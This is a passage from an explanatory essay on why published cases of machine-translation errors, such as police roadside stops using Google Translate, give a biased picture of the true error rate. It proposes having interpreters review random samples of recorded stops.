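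Published cases are therefore a small, unrepresentative sample of all translations. A handful of stories over nine years could fit almost any error rate. A blog that collects the scariest examples is also unlikely to include the many roadside conversations that went well.

Obvious errors are probably also over-represented. The bear and the suitcase, the missile and the chatbot's offer of neutral wording are all easy to recognise once someone reads them. A fluent sentence that doubles a dose may never be recorded as a case, because the patient, the doctor and the pharmacist can all blame the resulting illness on something else. Better translation may strengthen this bias by removing mainly the clumsy errors that people used to notice.

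Cases go out of date too. The two police stops used Google Translate as it was in 2017 and 2018, and a current model would very likely use the right verb for searching a car, *registrar* or *revisar*. The trooper's case remains worth studying because people still rely on translations they can't read, as he did.

To estimate an error rate, a police force could have interpreters review a random sample of recorded stops where officers used translation software, including stops that never led to a charge. If six of 200 recordings contained a misunderstood request for consent, the estimate would be 3%, with a margin of error of a few points. The sample would also show how often officers noticed a bad translation and asked again. Court cases almost never record these corrections because the problem was solved at the roadside.
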